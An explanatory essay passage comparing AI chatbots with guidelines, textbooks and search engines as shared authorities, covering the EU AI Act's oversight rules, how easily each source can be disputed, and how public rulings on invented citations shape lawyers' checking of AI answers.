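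The EU's AI Act covers some uses in both fields, including systems that assess creditworthiness or evaluate learning. Once its duties for high-risk systems apply, the people who oversee these systems must be able to understand, question and override them. But the act doesn't set how long a loan officer should spend on an application. Its most concrete checking requirement covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

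### Textbooks, guidelines and search engines

People relied on shared authorities long before AI. Medical students learn from the same textbooks, doctors follow national guidelines, and many people click on the first search result. These sources also lead people to make similar decisions, often for good reason. If a guideline leads every doctor to give the same effective treatment, the loss of variety does not harm patients.

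Guidelines may be better than chatbots at creating norms because they are public. A doctor who reads one knows that her colleagues have it too and may ask why if she doesn't follow it. A chatbot that repeats a guideline mainly spreads an existing norm to people who might not have read the guideline.

The more important difference is how easily people can dispute the source. A guideline normally names its authors and cites its evidence, and readers can challenge a particular sentence. A search engine usually offers several pages to compare. A chatbot can give each user a slightly different answer in private, so outsiders may not notice that many of them lean the same way. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno compare AI with the printing press, whose influence spread over generations and left a partly visible record. They expect AI's influence to spread faster and be harder to observe.

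AI may also bring more views into a discussion. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer can learn that she has grounds to challenge an eviction, and a patient can ask about treatments that the local doctor never mentions. If people would otherwise have accepted whatever a landlord or doctor said, AI could make decisions more varied and weaken the norm of deferring to them. This is more plausible when people use AI to find options than when they adopt its first recommendation.

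Norms also change through open argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of smoking in public without asking, which became unacceptable. People who dislike the effects of AI can argue against them in the same way, and published rulings on invented citations have already given lawyers a public reason to check AI answers. Lawyers learn from each ruling what judges expect, and they know that other lawyers have learned it too. Patients have no comparable ruling to show them how carefully to check a chatbot's answer about a cough.
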